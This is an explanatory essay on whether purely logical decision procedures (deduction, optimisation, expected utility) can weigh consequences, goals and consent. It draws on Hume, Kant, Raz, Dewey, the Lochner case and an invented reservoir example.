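# Consequences, consent and what people want in rational decision-making

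## What does the argument say, and what is a purely logical decision procedure?

A decision procedure is a fixed method that takes a description of a situation and returns an act. A tax office that applies a table of rates uses one, and so does a delivery firm that computes its shortest route. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have long disagreed about how much of a decision such methods can settle. One recurring objection is that a purely logical procedure leaves out some questions a sensible person would ask early on: whether the act is a good idea, what its consequences will be, and whether the people it affects want it or have agreed to it.

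The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum gave an early version of this argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He distinguished deciding, which is computation and can be programmed, from choosing, which is the product of judgment. Judgment can take in emotion and other non-mathematical factors. According to Just Tech's summary, he concluded that people should never let computers make important decisions.

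A later version comes from *System Error* (2021), by three Stanford professors, Rob Reich, Mehran Sahami and Jeremy Weinstein. The book grew out of an undergraduate course, according to Stanford HAI's *Rebooting the System* (2021). In an extract published by Time, the three complain that engineers take the worth of their goals for granted. They also describe "success disasters", in which reaching one goal damages others. For example, farmers now raise a chicken for slaughter in 35 days instead of 55, which has added to methane emissions, heart disease and the risk of new viruses. They also recall a dinner in Silicon Valley about founding a state to maximise scientific progress. When Reich asked whether it would be a democracy, he was told that democracy is too slow and that science needs a well-meaning technocrat in charge.

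The computer scientist Benjamin Recht renewed the objection in *The Irrational Decision* (2026). According to the description on The Living Library, the book explains why "only humans can resolve fundamentally political or value-based questions". The mathematician and programmer Kun (2026), reviewing the book, agreed with much of it but thought computers were beside the point, since people could have used pencil and paper to produce all the failures Recht describes. That seems right, and it widens the subject beyond computers, because a clerk with a rule book follows a decision procedure as much as a machine does.

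### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. A logical procedure works only on the premises and goals that somebody gives it.
2. Logic does not supply the answer to whether an act is a good idea, what will follow from it, or whether people want it.
3. Therefore a purely logical procedure cannot consider any of these things.

Step 2 has good support. Philosophers use the term "structural rationality" for coherence among a person's beliefs and intentions, as opposed to having good reasons for them. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, call judgments of coherence formal because one can make them while ignoring much of what the beliefs are about. In their example, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist can agree that these beliefs clash, even though they disagree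 about which one he should give up.

Instrumental rationality has a similar limit. It consists in taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. If he intends to press it, his attitudes are coherent. In another of the entry's examples, a woman wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle of petrol, believing it to be gin. Her intention fits her belief too. A check for coherence would not show that the madman's goal is bad or that the bottle contains petrol. The dispute over whether reason in some richer sense can judge a goal goes back to Hume and Kant, and Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, still count it among the field's large questions.

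Step 3 follows directly from step 2 only if "purely logical" means using only the laws of logic. If the procedure can also use premises, a fact about consequences, or about who has agreed to what, might be one of them. In the same way, a family that budgets by arithmetic can include its rent by writing down the amount, even though arithmetic does not supply it. Nobody could decide anything with the laws of logic alone, because without premises they yield only truths such as "either the council builds here or it does not".

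More often the phrase seems to mean any method that goes from stated inputs to an act by fixed steps. The argument then needs the further premise that the missing considerations cannot be inputs, or that they change into something else when they are made into inputs. How plausible this premise is depends on the kind of procedure, and the critics have at least three kinds in mind.

### Three kinds of procedure and one reservoir

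An invented case shows how they differ. A council must build a reservoir, and two sites would hold enough water. Nobody lives at site B, but site A is 30 million cheaper. Building at site A would flood the homes of 40 households, who refuse to move.

**Deduction from rules** fits the word "logical" best. The council writes down rules and facts and works out what follows from them, where a conclusion follows if it cannot be false while all the premises are true. If the rule book requires the council to build on the cheapest adequate site, it follows from the cost figures that the council must build at A. If the rule book instead forbids flooding an occupied home without the occupier's agreement, A is ruled out. If it contains both rules, the council can derive both that it must build at A and that it must not. The council is then in Ravi's position, because deduction shows that the rules conflict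 but not which one should take priority.

If Hume's Law is correct, the council also cannot do without rules and reason from the costs and the refusals alone. Hume's Law is the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail normative conclusions, or that one cannot get an "ought" from an "is". Russell proves a precise version of it in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, though the abstract of her 2023 book *Barriers to entailment* calls the thesis highly controversial.

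**Optimisation** means choosing the option that makes some quantity, called the objective, as large or as small as possible within any constraints. A constraint is a condition an option must meet to be eligible, however well it scores on the objective. The textbook chapter *Optimization and constraint* divides the work into modelling, solution and evaluation, and places the choice of an objective in the modelling phase, before anyone searches for the best option.

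The modern form of the method came out of military planning. In 1947 George Dantzig, a mathematical scientist at the Pentagon, was working on US Air Force problems that had far too many feasible plans to compare. Phil Tinline writes in *The Cult of Optimization*, an essay in The Ideas Letter, that commanders had narrowed such choices using rules drawn from experience and "mature judgment". Dantzig wanted them to state a precise goal instead, so that his algorithm could optimise for it. His method, linear programming, optimises a linear cost function subject to linear constraints (Bultheel 2026, in a review of Recht's book).

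For the council, the simplest such problem is:

minimise *c*(*x*), where *x* is A or B, subject to *w*(*x*) ≥ *d*

Here *c* is the cost of a site, *w* the water it would hold and *d* the amount the town needs. Both sites would hold enough, and *c*(A) is 30 million below *c*(B), so the answer is A. The calculation leaves out the 40 households. If the council adds a second constraint, that no home may be flooded without its occupiers' agreement, A is no longer eligible and the same method returns B.

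The method therefore works only once people have decided what to put into it. In Kun's summary, Recht's conditions for using it are that the objective must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, and that the relevant stakeholders must agree that a mathematical solution will do for practical purposes. The council may well not meet the last condition, since the households are stakeholders and are unlikely to accept a comparison of costs. Henry Farrell, in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, quotes Recht's remark that where people cannot agree on a cost function, it is unclear what they gain from the machinery of optimisation.

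**Expected-utility choice** deals with uncertainty. The council lists the possible outcomes of each act, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the results:

*EU*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *x*) × *u*(*o*)

Here *p*(*o* | *x*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the council does *x*, and *u*(*o*) is the value, or utility, of that outcome. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) stresses that the utilities are those of whoever is deciding. They come from that agent's own rankings. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must score 3/4. The entry calls the theory a "minimal account of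 rationality", one that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

A council using this rule would ask what might happen at each site, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Suppose it cares only about money, and that a court case brought by the households would add 50 million to the cost of A. If the chance of a case is 0.4, the expected extra cost is 20 million and A is still ahead by 10 million. If the chance is 0.7, the expected extra cost is 35 million and B is ahead by 5 million. The refusal now counts, but only as a legal risk. The council could also treat the loss of the homes as bad in itself. The rule allows this but doesn't specify how bad the loss is.

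| Procedure | Takes as input | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction from rules | Rules and statements of fact | Whatever follows from them: an act that the rules require, forbid or permit, or a contradiction |
| Optimisation of a fixed objective | Options, an objective and any constraints | The eligible option with the best score |
| Expected-utility choice | Options, their possible outcomes, and a probability and a utility for each outcome | The option with the highest expected utility |

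Any principle of choice uses some kinds of information and rules out others, as the economist Sen (1986) observed in *Information and invariance in normative choice*. Majority decision, for example, uses people's votes but takes no direct account of how rich or poor they are, or of how intensely they care (Sen 2011, *The Informational Basis of Social Choice*). Methods that don't look mathematical therefore leave things out too, so a critic of the council's method has to explain which omission matters and why nobody could repair it.

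### Wanting, agreeing and the will of a group

The third question in the argument, whether people want the act or have agreed to it, covers both preference and consent. A preference is an attitude that ranks one option above another, while consent is a person's own act of permitting what would otherwise wrong them. A person can have one without the other. One householder in the valley might prefer a new house in town to her present one and still refuse to let the council flood the old one. Her neighbour might hate the idea of moving but agree to it for the town's sake. The 40 households' refusal to move establishes that they withhold consent, but it gives little evidence of how they rank the alternatives or how strongly they feel.

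Popular will is what a group wants as a group, if there is such a thing. If the council held a referendum and most of the town voted for A, the cheaper site, some people would say that the town wanted A, but the 40 households still would not have agreed. A critic who says the council ignored "what people want" might mean the households' preferences, their refusal or the view of the whole town. In this case, the town's vote and the households' refusal favour different sites.

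### Could not, was not told to, or got it wrong

The word "cannot" in step 3 is similarly ambiguous. Critics who say that a procedure cannot consider something often conflate three complaints, which need different evidence and different remedies.

The most serious complaint is that the procedure cannot represent the consideration at all. A ballot paper with room for a single cross cannot record how much a voter cares. Letting voters spread points across the options would help, so the defect lies in this procedure and not in formal procedures generally. The general claim, that no formal procedure can represent certain considerations, is much bolder. Tinline asks how anyone could quantify social peace or kindness, and Recht, quoted by Farrell, holds that people cannot mechanise a problem unless they can cleanly state its actions, outcomes and measurements. Part of the loss of a valley community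 may be impossible to state in those terms.

A milder complaint is that the procedure could have represented the consideration, but nobody included it. The council's first calculation is an example, since one extra constraint would account for the refusals. Many of the critics' best-known cases look like this. Methane is measurable, and a planner could have set a limit on it when farms began to raise chickens faster. Tinline describes companies that dismiss whatever lies outside their objective as an "externality", and he suggests constraints as part of the cure. In such cases, whoever drew up the problem is to blame. The dinner guest who ruled out democracy had considered it and thought it would hinder his goal.

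A decision procedure can also include a consideration but represent it wrongly. This usually happens through a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want. Reich, Sahami and Weinstein cite a 2016 memo by Andrew Bosworth, a vice president at Facebook, which showed that the company measured its success at bringing people together by growth in its number of users. Anything that connected more people counted as good, even if it harmed privacy or helped hate speech spread.

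The council could make this kind of mistake in good faith. Suppose it decides to count the households' loss and enters the market price of a house, say 300,000, for each of the 40. That adds 12 million to the cost of A, which is still ahead by 18 million. The two sites would be equal at 750,000 per household. A householder might reply that the market price is too low, because it leaves out the neighbours and the years spent there, and ask for a better estimate. Or she might reply that her house was never for sale and that no figure could represent her refusal. She would then be making the first and most serious complaint, rather than objecting to the proxy.

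## Can reason judge a goal, or only the means to it?

Someone who asks whether an act is a good idea may be asking about means or about ends. A councillor who asks it about the reservoir might want to know whether the dam will hold enough water, which is a question about means. She might also want to know whether saving 30 million is worth losing 40 homes, which is a question about ends. An engineer can answer the first question, but philosophers disagree about whether any kind of reasoning could answer the second.

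### Hume's argument

David Hume made the classic argument that reason judges only means. Philosophers since Plato had said that reason and passion conflict in the mind and that reason ought to win, as Mattey explains in the course notes *Of the influencing motives of the will*. Hume argued that no such conflict is possible, in the section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that has the same title as the notes. By "passion" he meant desires and emotions of every kind.

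Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that reasoning either traces relations among ideas, as mathematics does, or discovers what causes what, and that neither moves people to act unless they already care about something. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts only because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Hume then argues that only an impulse can resist another impulse. Since reasoning alone produces none, it cannot oppose a passion. He therefore concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

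Hume also argues that a passion cannot contradict the facts. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but he thinks a passion represents nothing. When he is angry, he is simply in a certain state, as he is when he is thirsty.

Hume therefore thinks a passion can be called unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, for example, stops wanting it when he learns that it isn't. Even then, Hume says, the mistake is in the judgment and not in the passion. Without such a mistake, there is nothing for reason to correct. So in his view it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...", to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, or to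 prefer what one admits is one's lesser good.

Hume isn't recommending any of these preferences. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he traces moral judgment to a moral sense, so he can condemn a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched as a monster without accusing him of bad reasoning. He also explains why people often believe that reason has restrained them. Some passions, such as benevolence and the love of life, are calm, and people mistake them for reason because they cause so little disturbance. On this account, a councillor who thinks it over coolly and decides that flooding the valley would be wrong is acting on a calm passion, together with beliefs about what the flood would do.

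The argument about motivation cannot by itself settle whether reason can judge goals, because a goal might be bad even if knowing this moved nobody to give it up. Hume therefore depends on the claim that passions do not represent anything, which many philosophers reject. They say that wanting something is, at least sometimes, seeing it as good, and that a person can be mistaken about whether it is good.

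Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, defended a similar conclusion in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). He called reason a "gun for hire" that can be used for good goals or bad ones. His argument relies on Hume's Law, rather than a theory of the passions. If facts alone never entail an "ought", as the law holds, any argument for a goal needs at least one premise about what is worth pursuing.

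Simon's argument fits decision procedures well, because it concerns what goes into them. It shows that some starting point must come from outside logic, but not that every goal is a starting point or that starting points are beyond criticism. Reasoning about facts also needs premises that logic does not supply, namely observations, yet few people conclude that reason cannot judge a factual claim.

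### Weber, Horkheimer and the charge that reason has shrunk

The sociologist Max Weber brought the contrast between means and ends into social science. In *Economy and Society* (1922) he distinguished two kinds of rational action. In instrumentally rational action, a person uses expectations about the world and other people to achieve ends he has weighed up. In value-rational action, he does something because he believes it is right or required for its own sake, whether or not it will succeed. A councillor who compares the sites by cost, yield and the risk of a lawsuit is being instrumentally rational. A colleague who votes against site A however much it would save, because she thinks a council must never drive people from their homes, is being value-rational. She might do so even though it leaves her worse off, and Amartya Sen would call that commitment.

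Weber's instrumentally rational person weighs the means to an end, the end against its side effects, and different ends against one another. Weber observed that value-rational action looks irrational from this point of view, and more so the more absolute the value, because the person pays less attention to consequences. Value-rational action is rational in that the person works out clearly what a value requires and acts on it consistently. Weber did not think science could show which ultimate values were correct.

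Max Horkheimer, a leading Frankfurt School theorist, thought that restricting reason to means was a disaster. In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) he contrasted "objective reason", which earlier philosophers had expected to reveal the right ends of human life, with "subjective reason", which finds suitable procedures for purposes that people take for granted. He argued that subjective reason had driven out objective reason, and that the claim that justice is better than injustice had come to sound as empty as the claim that red is more beautiful than blue. He feared that if no aim is reasonable in itself, people who oppose an injustice can no longer say that reason is on their side.

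Horkheimer may be right that people once expected more of reason and lost something when they stopped. Hume could accept this historical claim and still be right on the philosophical question of what reason can do. Horkheimer himself doubted that anyone could simply go back to the older systems, and he criticised contemporaries who tried to revive medieval philosophy.

Defenders of instrumental rationality also reply that this kind of reasoning is not to blame for the ends it serves. A council that wants to treat the households justly still has to work out how to do so. Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), called instrumental rationality the default theory because every other theory of rationality includes it, though he doubted that it was the whole story. Many of the disasters that critics attribute to calculation are also examples of bad calculation. The farmers who raise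 chickens in 35 days presumably also care about the climate and their customers' health. If so, they have chosen poor means to their goals taken together. Jürgen Habermas, a later member of the Frankfurt School, also accepted that instrumental reason has a legitimate place. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he distinguished it from a second kind of rationality, which people use when they try to reach agreement by giving one another reasons.

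These replies answer the complaint that calculating the means to a goal does harm, but not the complaint that it is insufficient. To answer that, we have to ask whether reason can do more than calculate means.

### Kant and Korsgaard on ends

Immanuel Kant thought that reason could test what a person proposes to do, including the goal. He agreed that skill in choosing means is neutral. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he remarks that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are equally good as instructions.

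In one version of the test, a person states the policy she would be acting on, which Kant calls a maxim. She then imagines a world in which everyone acts on it and asks whether she could consistently will to act on it in that world. Kant's example is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it on a promise he knows he won't keep. His policy works only if other people don't follow it, because if everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and he could not get the loan.

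That example mostly condemns a means, since there is nothing wrong with wanting money. Kant comes closer to testing an end with the example of a prosperous man who decides never to help anyone. The man can imagine a world where everyone does the same, but Kant argues that he cannot will it, because he too will sometimes need help. A second version of Kant's test requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Under this version, the council would have to ask whether flooding the valley treats the households merely as an obstacle.

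Critics of purely logical procedures often appeal to Kant, but the first version of his categorical imperative looks for inconsistency, which makes it one of the most logical tests of conduct that any philosopher has proposed. If it works, something close to deduction can reject a goal, and the critics are wrong to say that logic has no bearing on whether an act is a good idea.

A standard objection to the test is that the result depends on how one describes the policy. Building at site A could be described as "build on the cheapest adequate site", which seems harmless if every council does it, or as "destroy people's homes against their will whenever it saves money", which councillors with homes of their own could hardly will. The test gives little help in deciding which description is relevant.

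Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, tried to show that even reasoning about means depends on more than Hume allows. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she asks what would count as breaking the rule that one should take the means to one's ends. She imagines Howard, a man in his thirties who needs a course of injections now to live past fifty. He refuses because needles terrify him.

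Howard seems irrational because he wants a long life but refuses needles out of fear. But if a person's end is simply whatever he wants most at the time, Howard's refusal shows that he wants to avoid needles more than he wants a long life, and refusing is the perfect means to that end. On this view nobody could knowingly fail to pursue his own end, and a rule that nobody can break cannot guide anyone. To say that Howard has gone wrong, one must say that a long life has some authority over him even while his fear is stronger. Korsgaard concludes that the rule of taking the means to one's ends needs another principle to give those ends authority.

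A Humean can reply that wanting something is different from deciding on it. If Howard has decided to look after his health, he can break the rule by failing to carry out that decision, however much he wants to avoid the needle. A Kantian may answer that a decision he is free to drop whenever he feels afraid has no authority either. But even if Korsgaard is right, her argument shows only that a person must regard his ends as worth pursuing, which a poisoner who believes in his cause also does.

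### Raz and Sobel

The legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, assumes that some reasons for action do not depend on what anybody wants. A would-be murderer, he says, cannot give himself a reason to poison his victim just by making the killing his goal. People can also have reasons to pursue means to things they do not want. Raz imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old. She still has a reason to feed the child, so it would be odd to say that she has no reason to buy food.

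Raz generalises this into the facilitative principle. If a person has a reason to do something, and no other reason defeats it, then she has a reason to carry out one of the possible plans that would enable her to do it, whatever her own goals are. In the reservoir case, the principle implies that if the council has an undefeated reason to spare the valley, it has a reason to look for ways of doing so, even if no councillor has made this a goal. Whether an act is a good idea then depends on what is really valuable. Raz says at the outset that he is assuming there are such values, and he does not try to prove it to a Humean.

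Raz also accepts that a murderer who forgets to buy the poison goes wrong in the same way as a person with a decent aim who neglects the means to it. He explains the fault as a failure of the capacity to respond to what one takes to be reasons, and denies that it belongs to a special kind of rationality concerned with means and ends. Weakness of will or chronic dithering can stop a person from taking the means to a goal, but either can also stop her from adopting a goal she believes she should have.

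In *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, a reply in the same journal, David Sobel (2005) accepts Raz's distinction between having reasons and functioning well as a reasoner, but not his claim about instrumental rationality. Sobel doubts that Raz's examples support that claim. Someone who dithers over which goal to adopt may already have the goal of not wasting time, or of following her own advice, in which case she too is failing to take the means to an end. If the examples do succeed, Sobel thinks they support widening the idea of instrumental rationality rather than abandoning it. What he calls "broad" instrumental rationality would also cover people who fail to adopt the goals they recommend to themselves.

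Sobel compares this with the difference between validity and soundness in logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. A person who acts faithfully on terrible values is like someone who argues validly from a false premise. Sobel calls a failure to follow one's own judgment "executive" and a failure to find out what is valuable "investigative".

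Dithering spoils the choice of both ends and means, but Sobel seems to be right that this does not show that only one kind of rationality is involved. Tiredness makes people worse at both spelling and arithmetic, and these are still different skills. But his comparison does not help anyone who thinks that goals are beyond assessment, because speaking of soundness in the choice of goals assumes that a person's values can be mistaken, much as a premise can be false. Sobel also notes that, on some Kantian views, the contrast no longer holds in the extreme case, presumably because terrible values would turn out to be incoherent if examined closely enough.

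### What a Humean can still criticise

Even without Kant or Raz, reason gives us more grounds to criticize a goal than the line about the scratched finger suggests, because Hume himself allows criticism of a goal that rests on a false belief. Suppose the council wants a reservoir because it expects the town to double in size, but the forecast contains an error. Once the councillors learn of the error, they may stop wanting the reservoir, as Hume's man stops wanting the fruit.

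Goals can also conflict. The council may want to keep taxes down, honour a promise to protect rural villages and finish within two years, but be unable to do all three. Hume did not count this as a failure of reason, since he thought a person could knowingly prefer a lesser good without error. Many of his successors are stricter and require a person's preferences to at least be consistent with one another.

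A goal may also be too vague to act on. Nobody can find the means to "a secure water supply" without knowing how much water the town needs and how severe a drought it must survive. Bernard Williams, whose essay *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) is an influential modern statement of a broadly Humean view, counted removing such vagueness as part of practical reasoning. One of his examples is a person who wants an entertaining evening and has to decide what would make it one. The council might similarly discover that it wants protection from drought rather than a reservoir as such, and that mending leaky pipes would also provide it. John Dewey would have wanted the town's residents to help work this out, and Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that are unsure of their goals allows similar corrections.

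People can use reason to assess a goal without claiming that it is good or bad in itself, and formal methods can help. Deduction can show that two goals conflict, and statistics can correct a forecast. Optimising a fixed objective helps least of the three, because the calculation will not show that somebody made a vague goal precise in the wrong way.

Suppose the council's leader hates the 40 families and wants to drive them out of the valley. She has no false beliefs about them and knows they have done her no harm. Her aim is specific and conflicts with nothing else she wants, since she doesn't care about money, her reputation or her job. She chooses site A because it will flood their homes. The philosopher Allan Gibbard discusses a purer case, an ideally coherent Caligula who aims to make other people suffer.

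The Humean criticisms do not apply to the council's leader. Williams accepted this consequence in a later essay, using the example of a man who treats his wife badly. He said that we can call the man cruel, selfish or brutal, but that the man has no reason to change if nothing in his motives would lead him to do so. A Humean can condemn the leader in the same terms and vote her out, but cannot tell her that she has reasoned badly.

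Kantians try to go further. Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that anyone who acts for reasons must value her own humanity, and is therefore committed to valuing it in others. In a commentary printed with her lectures, G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso could follow his own code with the same sense of obligation and not arrive at morality. The doubtful step is from "my humanity matters to me" to "humanity matters in everyone", and a coherent villain has no obvious reason to take it. On Raz's view, the leader has good reason to leave the families alone whatever she feels, which is the verdict most people want. But Raz assumes that some values are independent of anyone's wishes, and the leader could deny that.

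People this consistent must be rare. Most persecutors believe falsehoods about their victims, and many also feel some affection or shame that conflicts with what they are doing, so the Humean criticisms would apply to them. But a conflict between goals does not determine which one to give up. A leader who hated the families and also pitied them could become consistent by getting rid of the pity.

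### Mudd on intelligence and optimisation

The philosopher Sasha Mudd revived the dispute in 2026 with an essay for the magazine Aeon. She describes hearing a well-known computer scientist say that large language models optimise and get better at it through experience, and that this is intelligence. In the extracts in Science and Culture's *The Exceptional Place of Human Reason* (2026), she draws on Kant to reply that reason does more than choose efficient means to ends that come from elsewhere. It can also question whether an end deserves to be pursued, and whether pursuing it would turn other people into mere tools. In Philstar's business column *AI can learn a lesson from Hume and Kant*, which retells the essay, the objection is that optimisation always needs a target, which the machine does not select.

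Others define intelligence much as the computer scientist does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, according to *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, from the newsletter Notes from the Circus, which contrasts this with the AI researcher François Chollet's definition, efficiency in acquiring skills. Anyone may define the word as Bostrom does, but the definition doesn't show that instrumental reasoning is the only power people have that deserves to be called reason. Mudd needs to dispute only that further claim.

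Mudd argues that a merely mechanical being is pushed along by its prior states, while a rational being can act for the sake of a future it has imagined, such as a repaired friendship or a reformed law. But a chess program also evaluates positions that have never occurred, so imagining a future cannot be what distinguishes rational beings. Mudd adds that a rational being originates the future it pursues. Hume would object that the person who imagines mending a friendship already cares about the friend. An appeal to Kant also need not exclude machines. Another Aeon essay, inspired by Kant and Hegel, proposes to analyse human freedom into its component parts and asks whether it can be computed.

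Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as Mudd's essay, *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, praises her account of the two philosophers but disagrees with her conclusion. He points out that she leaves out Hume's moral sense. Hume thought that people judge what they and others pursue through feelings of approval and disapproval, and without these feelings his account seems to leave people with only appetite and calculation.

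Downes also quotes Mudd's fear that people who grow used to prediction and nudging will lose confidence in asking which ends deserve their allegiance. People who aren't Kantians can share this fear. Even if Hume is right that people judge ends by sentiment, they could lose the habit of consulting it, for example by accepting whatever target a planning department has put into its model.

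## Does deciding by logic leave out the consequences?

Deduction from rules is the procedure most open to the charge of leaving out consequences. Suppose the council has deduced from its rule about the cheapest adequate site that it must build at A, and an engineer then reports that the flood would also destroy the county's best farmland. The conclusion still follows, because in ordinary deductive logic adding premises never cancels a conclusion. The council can avoid building at A only by giving up or rewriting one of its premises. Logicians have devised "non-monotonic" systems in which new information can defeat an earlier conclusion, but someone still has to specify which information defeats which conclusions.

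American lawyers argued for much of the twentieth century about whether judges decide cases by deduction, and whether they should.

### Lochner and the bakers' hours

An 1895 New York law barred bakery employees from working more than ten hours a day or sixty hours a week. The state convicted Joseph Lochner, who owned a bakery in Utica, of letting an employee work longer. He appealed, and in *Lochner v. New York* (1905) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the limit on hours was unconstitutional.

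Justice Rufus Peckham's majority opinion, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Lochner v. New York*, resembles a deduction. The Fourteenth Amendment protects liberty, which includes the right to buy and sell labour. A state may restrict that right only through its "police power", its authority to protect things like public health and safety. In Peckham's view, the limit on bakers' hours did not really protect health, so the state had no power to impose it. He also objected that the law made no allowance for emergencies and in effect forbade employees to agree to longer hours.

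Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented alone. "General propositions do not decide concrete cases," he wrote in his *Dissent in Lochner v. New York*. Two people can agree that workers should be free to make contracts and that the state may protect their health, and still disagree about bakers. To reach a verdict they must also judge how dangerous bakeries are and how much danger justifies a restriction. Holmes thought the majority had relied on laissez-faire economics, which the Constitution does not contain. His own opinion of that theory, he added, had nothing to do with the right of a majority to turn its opinions into law. (Finding out what a majority wants has difficulties of its own.)

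Holmes was therefore objecting mainly to who had decided. Justice John Marshall Harlan, in a separate dissent, discussed what long hours do to bakers, citing medical writers on flour dust, heat and lack of sleep. Peckham had considered the same question but concluded that baking was less healthy than some trades and much healthier than others. The majority did consider consequences, so *Lochner* is a better example of how presenting a decision as a deduction can make a disputed judgment about facts look like a point of law.

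The legal scholar Roscoe Pound objected more directly to the neglect of consequences. In "Mechanical Jurisprudence" (1908), he complained that courts treated freedom of contract as a premise and deduced results from it without asking how those results would affect people in their actual working conditions. An employee who must take the job on offer or go hungry gains little from the freedom to refuse its terms. Pound thought people should value a legal system for what it achieves rather than for the elegance of its reasoning.

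That test does not automatically condemn *Lochner*. Teaching American History reports that libertarian defenders of the decision argue it protected people with fewer resources. They also point to *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917), in which the Court struck down a Louisville law that stopped white people from selling property to black people on mostly white blocks, and the reverse. On their account, liberty of contract protected a minority in that case. If they are right, the same principle did harm in some cases and good in others, so nobody can judge its consequences by looking only at the bakers.

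### Dewey's other logic

Holmes wrote in *The Common Law* (1881) that the life of the law has been experience rather than logic. The philosopher John Dewey agreed with most of what Holmes meant but not with his use of the word "logic". In *Logical Method and Law* (1924), Dewey said Holmes was thinking only of the syllogism, the kind of argument that goes from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal".

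Dewey asked what use the syllogism proving Socrates mortal would have been at his trial. The jurors already knew he was mortal. They had to decide whether he should die at a particular time and in a particular way, and no general truth about men could settle that. A prosecutor could have offered a better syllogism: whoever corrupts the young must die, Socrates corrupts the young, so Socrates must die. But the jurors would then have had to decide whether to accept its premises. Dewey thought this was the difficult part of reasoning, and he was content to leave the rest to a machine.

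Dewey observed that people rarely begin with premises. A lawyer starts from the conclusion that would help her client, looks for facts and rules that support it, and revises her choice of each as she learns more about the other. Dewey did not admire the lawyer's bias, but he thought all inquiry moves back and forth in a similar way. Once a judge has reached a decision, he has to justify it to other people, and he writes it up as though it had followed from settled principles. Dewey accepted that judges must give reasons, since otherwise the parties would have to take a ruling on authority. But he complained that judges and lawyers mistake the tidy written version for the reasoning that produced the decision.

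Dewey wanted to replace the syllogism with "a logic relative to consequences rather than to antecedents". Judges would treat general rules as working hypotheses and revise them based on what happens when courts apply them. In his main historical example, principles of free contract and free use of property had helped to release eighteenth-century trade from feudal restrictions. Courts later treated the same principles as absolute, and they became obstacles to reform. Dewey was sympathetic to reform, but he warned that newer rules made in the name of "social justice" could also come to be treated as absolute.

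The council's rule about the cheapest adequate site might have a similar history. Perhaps an earlier council adopted it to stop members from steering contracts towards their friends' land, and it worked well as long as nobody lived on the sites. Dewey would have the council ask whether the rule still works when the cheapest site is a village. To answer, the council needs a forecast of each choice's results and a standard for judging them. Dewey's article supplies neither, so two honest councillors could follow his method and reach opposite decisions.

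### Why follow a rule that gives a bad result?

Defenders of rules take this disagreement as a reason not to let officials weigh consequences afresh in every case. Among other things, they argue that people need to know in advance what courts will do. A householder thinking of adding a room wants to know whether the council can later flood it. Dewey called this need legitimate, but he distinguished practical certainty from the theoretical certainty of a proof. Courts can be fairly regular, but no set of rules could cover every future case by deduction. He thought that pretending otherwise makes the law less predictable, because people in a new situation have to guess which old rule the court will apply.

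Rules also help officials treat like cases alike. Without a rule, a judge might spare one householder's home and flood her neighbour's because she told her story more movingly. Many people value equal treatment even when it doesn't improve the overall result.

Another argument is that judges who may weigh consequences will do whatever they like. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* 78 that the courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". Colangelo, in *Limits of Logic and Procedure*, connects this ideal with the late Justice Antonin Scalia, who wanted judges to look for the intent that a reasonable reader would gather from the text of a law. She replies that the original meaning of a text is often unclear, so the judge's own beliefs still influence the decision, though she concedes that Scalia's approach leaves them less room than a moral reading of the Constitution would.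 *Lochner* is awkward for both sides. Pound could cite it against judges who deduce from principles, but if Holmes was right about the majority, it also shows that judges may apply their own economics when a vague principle leaves them free to do so.

At least two of these arguments appeal to consequences. If people should follow a rule because doing so makes life predictable and restrains officials, then the good results of having the rule justify ignoring the results of a particular case. Richard Wasserstrom, who worked in both law and philosophy, based a proposal on this idea in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). A judge would justify a decision by showing that it follows logically from a legal rule, and would justify the rule by showing that having it does more good than having a different one.

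Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose ten councils are each considering flooding an inhabited valley. Flooding would do 10 units of good overall in each of two cases and 20 units of harm in each of the other eight. If the councils judge case by case, they correctly flood the two, but they also flood three of the eight because they are eager to save money. The total is 2 × 10 − 3 × 20 = −40. A rule against flooding inhabited valleys would be wrong in two cases but still do better, with a total of 0. Councils that never made mistakes would score +20 without the rule. The case for the rule therefore depends on how badly officials judge case by case.

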